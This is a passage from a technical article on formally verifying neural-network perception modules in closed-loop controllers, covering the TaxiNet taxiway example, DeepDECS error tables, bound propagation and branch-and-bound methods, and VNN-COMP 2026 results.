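# Neural Network Verification for Perception Modules in Learning-Enabled Controllers

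## The perception module in a control loop, and what a verifier can tell us about it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on whole sets of inputs, including untested ones. It grew out of formal verification, the older discipline of proving that software and hardware meet a specification. The procedure that carries out the proof, called a verifier, takes a network and an input or set of inputs, and decides or bounds a stated property of the network's output.

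Robots, cars and aircraft increasingly act on a neural network's interpretation of camera images. The perception module is the network that estimates the state of the world from sensor data, and the controller is the component that chooses actions based on that estimate. An error in the estimate can cause an error in the action, so a proof about the perception module should be useful to the controller's designer. It is less obvious how to use such a proof, because a verifier proves properties of a function from images to numbers, while an aircraft's safety depends on where it is on the ground.

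### The four parts of the loop

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides the system into four parts. The sensor is a camera on the aircraft. The perception module is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and returns the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the aircraft's angle to that line in degrees. The controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. The physical system is the aircraft on the tarmac, which moves to a new position. The camera takes its next image from there, so the four parts form a closed loop.

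The true state s is the real cross-track and heading error, and s_est is the network's estimate of it. A perfect network would always give s_est = s. On a set of 11,108 images from Boeing, TaxiNet's estimates were off by an average of about 1.2 metres in cross-track error and 7.9 degrees in heading error. The controller receives only s_est, so a wrong estimate can lead to a bad steering command, which changes what the camera photographs next.

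A further difficulty is that one aircraft position can produce many different images, depending on the light, the weather and any camera faults. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance have much the same structure. Established methods can handle the controller and the physics, though not always easily. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same four-part division and identifies modelling the sensor and the perception network as the central challenge.

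### Properties of the network and properties of the system

Boeing asked for two guarantees about the taxiing aircraft. It should never leave the taxiway, meaning its cross-track error stays within 8 metres, and it should never turn more than 35 degrees from the centre line, beyond which it is hard to manoeuvre. These system-level properties are defined on the aircraft's true state over a whole journey, without reference to images or networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues ask how likely the aircraft is to ever violate them.

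A typical network-level property is local robustness, which means that the prediction stays the same for every input within a distance epsilon of a given one. Researchers became interested in it because changes to an image too small for a person to see can change a network's prediction. Local robustness doesn't cover the system's physical environment or its behavior over time. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) calls the analysis of such input-output relations open-loop verification, in contrast to closed-loop verification, which checks whether the trajectory of the whole system is safe.

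Network robustness and system safety do not imply each other. A network may fail the robustness test on some images while the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because the next image yields a better estimate and the controller corrects the aircraft's course. A network could also be robust at every image and still consistently place the aircraft three metres too far to the left. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) say they developed DeepDECS, a method for designing controllers around a network's measured errors, because robustness verifiers cannot by themselves establish anything about the system.

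In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, an early but incomplete proposal for bridging the gap, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) consider a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. They split this requirement into two contracts, one for the braking system and vehicle and one for the network. The first requires the speed to fall to zero within three seconds if the perception module outputs "red", which conventional tools can check. For the second, they group training images that lie close together and share a label, draw a region around each group, and use a verifier to prove that every image in the region receives the same label as its centre. Together, the two contracts yield a proof about the car.

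That proof depends on two conditions that no verifier can check. The camera's image has to fall inside one of the verified regions, and every image in a "red" region has to show a red light. The paper presents the second condition as a hypothesis about dense groups of training images. It proposes guards that trigger a fail-safe action for images outside the regions, and it describes its evidence as conditional.

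### The verification problem

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the problem its general form. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to settle whether

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

that is, whether every input in X gives an output in Y. Local robustness is a special case. X becomes the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the given image and the bars stand for some measure of distance, such as the largest change in any one pixel. A classifier computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score, so Y becomes the set of outputs in which the score of the desired class exceeds all the others. Other choices of X and Y express other requirements, for instance that a steering command stays within a safe range.

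Testing cannot settle such a question because X is too large. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible values. A verifier therefore analyses the whole set at once and reports that the property holds, that it fails (often with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it also settles every case given enough time. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) notes that the exact problem, which a complete verifier must solve, is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and that solution times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed and compute a set that is guaranteed to contain all the outputs but may be too big. Suppose the property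 is that the output stays above 0, and the true outputs range from 0.1 to 0.7. A verifier that computes the looser range from −0.2 to 0.9 cannot confirm the property, although it holds. An unproved property may therefore be true, and a system that acts only on proofs will sometimes be needlessly cautious.

### Why a stable prediction can be wrong

A verifier takes the network's weights and a set of images as input, but not the true state, so it can show that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. A network that returned "on the centre line" for every image would pass every local robustness test. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) observes that in robustness verification only the centre of each region has a known correct answer, because a person has labelled it. In operation, even the centre has no known answer, because nobody labels the images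 from a moving aircraft. *Generate and Verify* (2020) also argues that robustness around one image does not show on which kinds of image a network will generally be correct.

A sound certificate can also mislead when the original image is labelled correctly, because the true label can change inside the certified region. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a network for handwritten digits with a certificate for 87% of the test images. The network classified each of those images correctly, and no change of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its prediction. They then changed images within that limit so that people would read a different digit. The network agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on 12% of those altered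 by hand, which is about as good as guessing among ten digits.

A limit of 0.4 is very large, and at the time digits were the only image task on which networks had become robust at any sizeable distance. For a taxiway camera and a small epsilon, a simpler failure probably matters more, where the network is wrong on the original image and stays wrong on all the images around it. But the effect also occurs at smaller distances. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to it than undefended networks.

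Judging whether a perception network is correct requires comparing its output with the true state. Labelled data supply the true state for a sample of images, so errors can be counted on that sample. A model of the sensor supplies it for every image the model can produce. Yang and Rinard specify a set of relevant states and an observation process g, where g(s) is the set of images that state s can give rise to. The correct answers for an image x are the values belonging to all states s with x in g(s), and the network's error at x is the distance from its output to the furthest of these values. In their example, g is the geometry of a camera above an idealised road, and they bound the error for every image that such a camera can take.

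The remaining option is to prove safety under an assumption about the error. Mitra and colleagues describe perception contracts, which are relations between s and s_est, such as the requirement that the estimate always lie within a distance r of the true state. Such a contract lets engineers verify the rest of the loop with established methods. Network verifiers cannot check the contract itself, because it refers to a true state that the image does not contain, so engineers have to support it with data.

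### Uncertainty that more data would reduce, and uncertainty that it would not

The literature on control systems distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as the natural variability of the world, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from incomplete knowledge, which better models and more data can reduce. Calinescu and colleagues class a perception module's errors as aleatoric because the network has finished training and does not learn in operation.

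Whether a network's errors count as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what one can change. An engineer who can retrain the network can reduce its errors, perhaps by using more training data. A controller designer who receives a finished network can learn its error rates and plan for them, but can't improve them. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about the weather, which is a source of aleatoric uncertainty because it varies, and of epistemic uncertainty to the extent that engineers have modelled it badly or tested too little.

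The designer still has to estimate how often the network errs, and the uncertainty in that estimate is epistemic. Suppose a network misjudges the heading on 4% of images. A hundred test images might show two errors or seven, while ten thousand would give an estimate close to 4%. More test data do not change the error rate, but they make the estimate more precise, though only for the conditions they represent. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume in their taxiway study that images in operation come from the same unchanging distribution as the test images. If the light in operation differs from anything in the test set, the estimate may be wrong even with many test images.

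### Three routes from a verifier to a safe loop

Researchers have connected network verification to system safety in three ways, which differ mainly in how they include the true state in the analysis.

The least demanding use of a verification result is as evidence of how likely a prediction is to be right. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes checking local robustness on each input as it arrives, as a sign of whether the network handles that input correctly. Robustness does not logically imply correctness, so one has to measure the link between them on labelled data. DeepDECS does this systematically. It runs n verifiers on every image of a labelled test set, records their true-or-false outputs as a verification result v = (v1, ..., vn), and counts the network's errors separately for each v. Calinescu and colleagues use two checks.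 One is local robustness, and the other is whether the network's confidence, after calibration, reaches 0.8. The second is statistical and proves nothing about the network, but it is acceptable here because the checks serve only to separate more reliable predictions from less reliable ones. The controller can then proceed after a prediction that passed both checks and hold back after one that failed them. This method yields a probability of safety, whose accuracy depends on the quality of the test set.

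Another approach turns verified outputs into a perception error bound, a limit on the distance between s_est and s. The controller's designer can then treat the perception module much like an instrument with a known tolerance. Yang and Rinard's road camera is one example. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) is another. It uses techniques from network verification to compute, from a single image, a set of positions and orientations that is certain to contain the camera's true one. This guarantee assumes a known target, such as standard runway markings, a geometric model of the camera, and a limit on how many pixels noise can change. Where no such model exists, calibration data can supply bounds that hold with a chosen probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets these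 bounds vary with the state, since a network may be more accurate in some regions than in others. It obtains much smaller reachable sets (sets containing every state the loop can enter) than a method whose bounds vary only with time.

The most ambitious approach verifies the whole loop together, replacing the camera with a model that generates the possible images for each state. Loose bounds are a serious obstacle because the network's outputs influence its next inputs, so, as Everett explains, any excess in the bounds compounds from one time step to the next. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies handle camera images directly, and that work on controllers whose inputs are already structured quantities, such as position and velocity, is better developed. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*,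 still call the vision-based case largely open. They tested their procedure on a simulated emergency-braking task with colour images, for which nobody had reported a verification result before, and it settled over 80% of the starting states, either by proving them safe or by finding a failure. A safety proof of this kind applies to a real car only to the extent that the generated images match what its camera would record.

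## How the verification methods work

A check on a perception module can be as simple as comparing two numbers or can involve a search that runs for days. A controller that uses the result while a vehicle is moving needs it before the next image arrives. DeepDECS, by Calinescu and colleagues, can use any verifier that is fast enough to run during operation. A positive result may show only that the network has usually been right in similar circumstances, or it may prove a statement about every image in a set.

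### Confidence after temperature scaling

A classifier turns its class scores z₁, ..., z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). These numbers look like probabilities but are often poor estimates. A network may give its preferred class 0.95 on a group of images and be right on only 80% of them. Temperature scaling, a correction that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017, divides every score by the same number T before applying the formula:

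p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

An engineer fits the temperature T on labelled images not used in training, so that the network's probabilities match the observed share of correct predictions as closely as a single parameter allows. A T above 1 makes the network less confident. Scaling by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same.

The check then accepts a prediction if the largest calibrated probability reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 in DeepDECS. Suppose a network scores two classes 3 and 1. Without calibration, the first class gets a probability of 0.88, so the check accepts the prediction. With T = 2, the probability drops to 0.73 and the check rejects the prediction. The check adds almost no computation to the prediction.

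Calinescu and colleagues call this a verification technique, which they define as any procedure that takes a classifier and an input and returns "true" if it rates the prediction as likely to be correct. Most of the literature reserves the term for proofs, and in that sense the threshold is only a statistical check. It gives no information about neighbouring images. Calibration also holds only on average over the images used to fit T, so the probabilities can be badly wrong for an unusual subgroup or in weather that those images did not include.

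### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has the constant L, then moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. To certify a classifier, one applies this to the margin, which is the difference between the highest score and the score of a rival class. The prediction can change only if some margin falls to zero. It therefore stays the same for every input within distance ε if, for each rival,

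margin > ε × L,

where L is the constant of that score difference. With a margin of 0.6, a constant of 10 and an ε of 0.05, the margin can shrink by at most 0.5, so the certificate holds. With a margin of 0.4 it fails, although the prediction may still be stable, because L describes the steepest change anywhere and the function may be much flatter around this input.

DeepDECS uses a version of this method called GloRo Nets, from Leino and colleagues, which adds the comparison to the network as an extra output. The hard part is finding L. Engineers commonly find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, then multiply these factors. The product is a valid constant but often far too large, since the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For an ordinary network, it can be so large that the method certifies almost nothing.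 Engineers therefore train the network to keep the constant small, which can reduce accuracy. Once they have computed L, each check takes only a few multiplications.

How much a given ε lets each input change depends on the distance measure and the number of inputs. Calinescu and colleagues use the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes, or ℓ2) and set ε to 0.05. The network in their robot example takes five numbers that describe the position and motion of another moving agent. A change spread evenly across them could shift each by about 0.02. A TaxiNet image consists of 216,000 numbers, so the same ε would allow an even change of only about 0.0001 in each. One brightness step in an ordinary digital image is far larger, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

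### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. A very small network shows how this works. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0.4 and 0.6.

Up to x = 0.5, the second term is zero and f(x) equals x. Beyond that point, both terms grow at the same rate, so f(x) stays at 0.5. The true range of outputs is therefore [0.4, 0.5]. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.55. This requirement holds, and a verifier has to prove it.

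Interval bound propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. The first ReLU lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0, 0.1]. Subtracting the intervals gives a lowest value of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and a highest value of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The result, [0.3, 0.6], is valid but too wide to prove the requirement. Its upper end assumes that x is 0.6 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second, which is impossible. Intervals lose the connection between two neurons that depend on the same input, and in a deep network this loss grows from layer to layer. (A Lipschitz bound does even worse here. The product of the two layers' factors is 2, although the slope of f never exceeds 1, and it gives the range [0.3, 0.7].)

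Linear bound propagation preserves much of that connection by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions of the input. The best-known version is CROWN. As Everett explains, it produces one linear function below the network's output and one above it, and a simple formula then gives their extreme values over the input set. A ReLU whose input is always positive, like the first one here, is already linear. The second has an input z = x − 0.5 that runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so it needs a relaxation:

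- The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph and is 0.5z + 0.05, which equals 0.5x − 0.2.
- The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives the line 0, and a slope of 1 gives x − 0.5.

Because f subtracts the second ReLU, the upper line gives the lower bound on the output, x − (0.5x − 0.2) = 0.5x + 0.2, whose lowest value is 0.4. The upper bound depends on the slope of the lower line. With slope 0, the upper bound is x − 0, which reaches 0.6, so the range is [0.4, 0.6] and the requirement remains unproved. With slope 1, the upper bound is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, and the range is exactly [0.4, 0.5].

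The choice of slope decides whether the proof succeeds, and the best slope varies by neuron and property. The tool α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the computed bounds and the true ones.

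The gap also depends on the size of the input set. If x runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the slope-0 bound rises to 0.8 while the true maximum is still 0.5. If x runs only from 0.4 to 0.48, the second ReLU is always zero and even plain intervals are exact. Splitting the input set can therefore tighten the bounds. If [0.4, 0.6] is split at 0.5, intervals are exact on the left piece, but the upper bound on the right piece is still 0.6. Halving the right piece lowers that bound to 0.55, which is just enough to prove the requirement.

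Everett describes a way to avoid unnecessary cuts of the input region. The tool first runs the network on random inputs and records the range of the outputs. It then stops dividing any piece whose computed bounds lie within that range, because that piece cannot widen the final answer. Cutting works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but for a small colour image with 3,072 values, one cut per value would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

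### Complete search

A complete verifier can instead branch on the neurons. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, and once the search has fixed this choice for every neuron, the network is linear. Only neurons whose input can take both signs need a branch. In the example this is the second ReLU:

- If x − 0.5 is at most 0, then f(x) = x with x between 0.4 and 0.5, so the outputs fill [0.4, 0.5].
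- If x − 0.5 is at least 0, then f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Together the two cases give [0.4, 0.5], which is exact for any choice of slope. Splitting into cases is hard to scale because 30 undecided neurons allow more than a billion combinations.

Branch and bound avoids most of them. It first computes linear bounds for the whole problem and branches on a neuron only if those bounds are too loose. It then repeats this for each of the two resulting cases, and stops working on a case once the bounds prove the property for it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that much or all of this work can run on a graphics processor, which makes it considerably more efficient.

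A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats the same search as a problem in logic. It looks for an x in the input set that violates the requirement, which here means an f(x) above 0.55. If the second ReLU is off, f(x) is at most 0.5, which is a contradiction. Assuming that the ReLU is on also leads to a contradiction, so no violation exists and the requirement holds. In a larger network, the solver records which combinations of assumptions led to a contradiction so that it never tries them again. The tool NeuralSAT combines this kind of learning with bound propagation.

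Mixed-integer programming hands the problem to an optimiser. Let y be the output of the second ReLU and δ a variable that may only be 0 or 1. Four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.1δ, y ≤ z + 0.1(1 − δ).

The constraints force y to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal z when δ = 1. The optimiser then maximises x − y and returns 0.5. Szász and colleagues warn that the general-purpose solvers behind the SMT and mixed-integer methods may contain heuristics that break soundness.

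In the worst case, the running time of all these searches grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. A search that runs out of time returns "unknown", as an incomplete method can.

### Random noise and mined rules

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent class. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) in Euclidean distance can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.32.

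The method needs no access to the network's internals, so it works for any architecture. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and the underlying network has to classify noisy images well. Because p has to be estimated from hundreds or thousands of noisy copies, the guarantee also holds only with a chosen probability. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that an early method for smoothed prediction sets ignored this sampling error, and that later work found the method's formal guarantees to be invalid.

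Another method mines rules from the values of the network's neurons. The engineer runs the network on labelled images and records, for each image, the values in a chosen layer and whether the prediction was correct. The engineer then fits a decision tree to this data to find thresholds that separate the correct predictions from the incorrect ones. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "the prediction is correct if neuron 12 is above 0.3 and neuron 40 is below 1.1". Checking a rule takes only a few comparisons, so it is suitable for filtering out doubtful inputs at run time.

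A mined rule is a statistical finding. If it holds for 400 out of 400 images, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. This bound is valid only if the images were not used to mine the rule, because the algorithm selects rules that fit the images it mines. A verifier can sometimes prove that the network assigns the same class to every input that satisfies the rule.

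### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a positive answer establishes | Strength of guarantee | Cost per input | Demands on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The calibrated probability of the predicted class is at least 0.8 | Statistical | Almost none | Access to the scores, labelled images to fit T |
| Lipschitz certificate | The prediction is constant within Euclidean distance ε | Proof, incomplete | Almost none once L is known | Training that keeps L small |
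| Interval bounds | All outputs lie in a computed range | Proof, incomplete, often very loose | A few predictions | Usually training for tight intervals |
| Linear bounds | All outputs lie in a computed range | Proof, incomplete, tighter | More than intervals, growing with depth | Layer types that the tool supports |
| Complete search | The property holds, or a counterexample exists | Proof in either direction, given enough time | Seconds to days | Mostly ReLU networks with few undecided neurons |
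| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed prediction is constant within a radius | Proof that holds with a chosen probability | Hundreds or thousands of predictions | Good accuracy on noisy images |
| Mined rules | The input fits a pattern that went with correct predictions | Statistical | A few comparisons | Access to the neurons, labelled images |

The realistic options for checking every camera image are the confidence threshold, the Lipschitz certificate, mined rules and, on small networks, interval or linear bounds. Complete search is mainly suited to the design phase, when an engineer can leave it running overnight. Both checks in DeepDECS need little computation.

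### What the tools can verify

The best evidence of how well current tools perform comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Its organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

The regular track of the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before, and settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported the same in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

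Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679 instances settled.

The overall figure includes many small networks. The results of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
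|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| MetaRoom (indoor robot camera) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |

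The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every instance on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. There are also only 18 VGG-16 properties, and some of them change only a single pixel.

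The size of the input set also matters. One benchmark joins an image generator to a taxiing controller, so the combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. In MetaRoom the camera moves, much as a robot's would, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

The solve rates for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate what the tools would achieve on a random sample of images, because the benchmark designers removed those that plain CROWN can verify. But the designers used CROWN to train the CIFAR-100 networks, and an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify. Neither effect is easy to quantify, so one cannot predict from the table how a tool would perform on a particular perception module.

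A simpler entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the search contributes. It looks for a counterexample, tries CROWN with and without optimised slopes, and then stops. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46%, but only 544 of these were proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Most of the proofs it missed needed branching, though removing easy images exaggerates the difference.

Time is the main obstacle to using complete search in a vehicle. The limit in the CIFAR-100 benchmark is 100 seconds per image. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only five inputs and 300 neurons, yet many of the winner's proofs on them took around two seconds. Large test sets also take a long time to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks trained for verifiability, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of all runs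 timed out. On the worst network 14% did, and those timeouts alone took almost 400 hours of computing.

### Wrong answers and floating-point error

A sound method can still return a false proof if the program has a bug or a rounding error. In 2026, VNN-COMP counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early prototype. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples.

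False proofs are harder to find than false counterexamples. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a violation or the organisers know the answer in advance, so the true number may be higher than the count. Two benchmarks address this problem: SAT ReLU, which encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, and SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples hidden from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer and eight of NeuralSAT's occurred on SoundnessBench.

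The vision transformer benchmark offers almost no such protection, because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. On this benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but its score is weak evidence of that until someone checks the proofs independently, because the benchmark could hardly have exposed false proofs and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere.

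Rounding causes a subtler problem because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result of a sum. Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first without tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, because more accepted counterexamples contradicted these tools' proofs.

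Such a tolerance changes what is being checked, since a property that holds exactly can fail when the tolerance is applied. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, but allow its output to miss a violation by up to 0.0001. A tool that reports such a near miss still receives its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools that proved the property.

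The network in a vehicle may compute slightly different results from the network that was verified. Szász and colleagues argue that current verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that uses exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results in a way that depends on the hardware and software. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Such an attack requires someone who can tamper with the network. Without tampering, the differences are normally tiny and matter only when a property holds by a very narrow margin, so engineers can reduce the risk by requiring a larger margin.

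One could also verify the program that runs. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the common file formats for networks omit details, such as the type of floating-point number, that a check of the program code would take into account. But general software verifiers do not scale to large networks, and in some settings they have produced many incorrect results. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such checks would catch bugs in the verifier but not differences between the verified network and the deployed one.

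The effect of a false proof depends on how the controller uses verification results. DeepDECS groups images by verification result and counts the errors in each group. If the verifier sometimes wrongly returns "true", that group becomes less reliable, but its error counts reflect this as long as the same verifier runs in operation. A controller that relies on a proven error bound has no such correction, so a single false proof can invalidate its safety guarantee.

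## From verification results to error probabilities

The first stage of DeepDECS, which Calinescu and colleagues call uncertainty quantification, turns the errors counted on a labelled test set into probabilities. It produces a table showing how often each combination of prediction and verification result occurs in each true state of the world.

### Splitting the test set

If n verifiers each return true or false, they can produce 2^n possible verification results v, and the test inputs that share a result form a group. The confidence and robustness checks together give four groups: inputs that pass both checks, only the confidence check, only the robustness check, or neither.

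For each group, an engineer fills in a confusion matrix C_v. Its entry C_v[k, k′] is the number of inputs in the group that belong to class k and that the network assigns to class k′, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The estimated probability of prediction k′ and result v, given true class k, is

p_kk′v = C_v[k, k′] / N_k,

where N_k is the number of class-k inputs in the whole test set, across all groups. For each true class these probabilities add up to 1, because every input receives exactly one prediction and one verification result.

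Dividing by N_k removes the effect of the class mix. A test set with half its inputs dangerous gives the same probabilities as one with a tenth dangerous, provided that the inputs within each class are typical of operation. DeepDECS takes the frequency of danger in the environment from a separate model of the system. The formula also treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, which is exact only for an infinitely large test set.

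With no verifiers, there is one group and one ordinary confusion matrix. An engineer may have to accept this if, for instance, a licence prevents access to the network's inputs in the finished product. Păsăreanu and colleagues also use confusion matrices in their taxiway study, but to analyse a controller that already exists. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* also estimates the distribution of outputs for each true state, but it separates the data by environment condition. The advantage of grouping by verification result is that the system can compute each new input's group itself.

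### The mobile robot

The main example is a robot that travels between waypoints, such as in a warehouse, and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether driving on would put the robot on a collision course (class 1) or not (class 2), and the controller then decides whether to wait. The network's five inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other agent and that agent's speed, angle and rate of turn.

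The data come from a two-dimensional simulator. The robot is a disc with a radius of 0.5 units that drives 10 units straight ahead at 1 unit per second. The other agent starts at a random point, up to 10 units to either side and up to 10 units ahead, with a random heading and a speed of up to 2 units per second. Calinescu and colleagues collected 10,000 cases with a collision and 10,000 without, and trained the network on 80% of them.

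Their worked example uses 49,000 test inputs and only the confidence check. Of these, 28,843 (59%) pass and 20,157 fail. The table gives the counts, with the probabilities from the formula in brackets.

| True class | Confidence check | Predicted "on collision course" | Predicted "not on collision course" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On collision course (5,621 inputs) | Passed | 2,302 (0.41) | 180 (0.03) |
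| On collision course | Failed | 2,786 (0.50) | 353 (0.06) |
| Not on collision course (43,379 inputs) | Passed | 1,266 (0.03) | 25,095 (0.58) |
| Not on collision course | Failed | 8,447 (0.19) | 8,571 (0.20) |

When the robot is not on a collision course, the network is right on 95% of the inputs that pass the check and 50% of those that fail it. When the robot is on a collision course, the difference is small (93% versus 89%). The check is therefore much better at detecting false alarms than missed collisions. The failed group contains 87% of all false alarms but only 66% of missed collisions, and it would contain 56% of missed collisions if the check result were unrelated to them.

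### What a prediction tells the robot

These accuracies assume that the true class is known, but the robot knows only the prediction and the verification result. Bayes' rule reverses the direction. If q is the share of occasions on which the robot really is on a collision course, then after prediction k′ and result v the probability of a collision course is

q × p_1k′v / (q × p_1k′v + (1 − q) × p_2k′v).

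In their model of the robot, Calinescu and colleagues set q to 0.25 for waypoints where the other agent is nearby. With the probabilities above, this gives:

| Prediction | Confidence check | Share of all predictions | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| On collision course | Passed | 12% | 82% |
| On collision course | Failed | 27% | 46% |
| Not on collision course | Passed | 44% | 1.8% |
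| Not on collision course | Failed | 16% | 9.6% |

Without the check, the probability of a collision course would be 57% after a warning and 3.9% after an all-clear. The check splits the all-clears into a large group with a risk of 1.8% and a smaller one with a risk about five times as high. This separation is much sharper than one would expect from the 93% and 89%. It arises because three quarters of the correct all-clears pass the check, while two thirds of the missed collisions fail it.

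The risk depends heavily on q. Collision courses make up only 11% of the 49,000 test inputs, and an engineer who calculated the risk directly from the test counts would get 0.7% and 4.0% for the two kinds of all-clear, less than half the values in the table.

### Discrepancies in the published numbers

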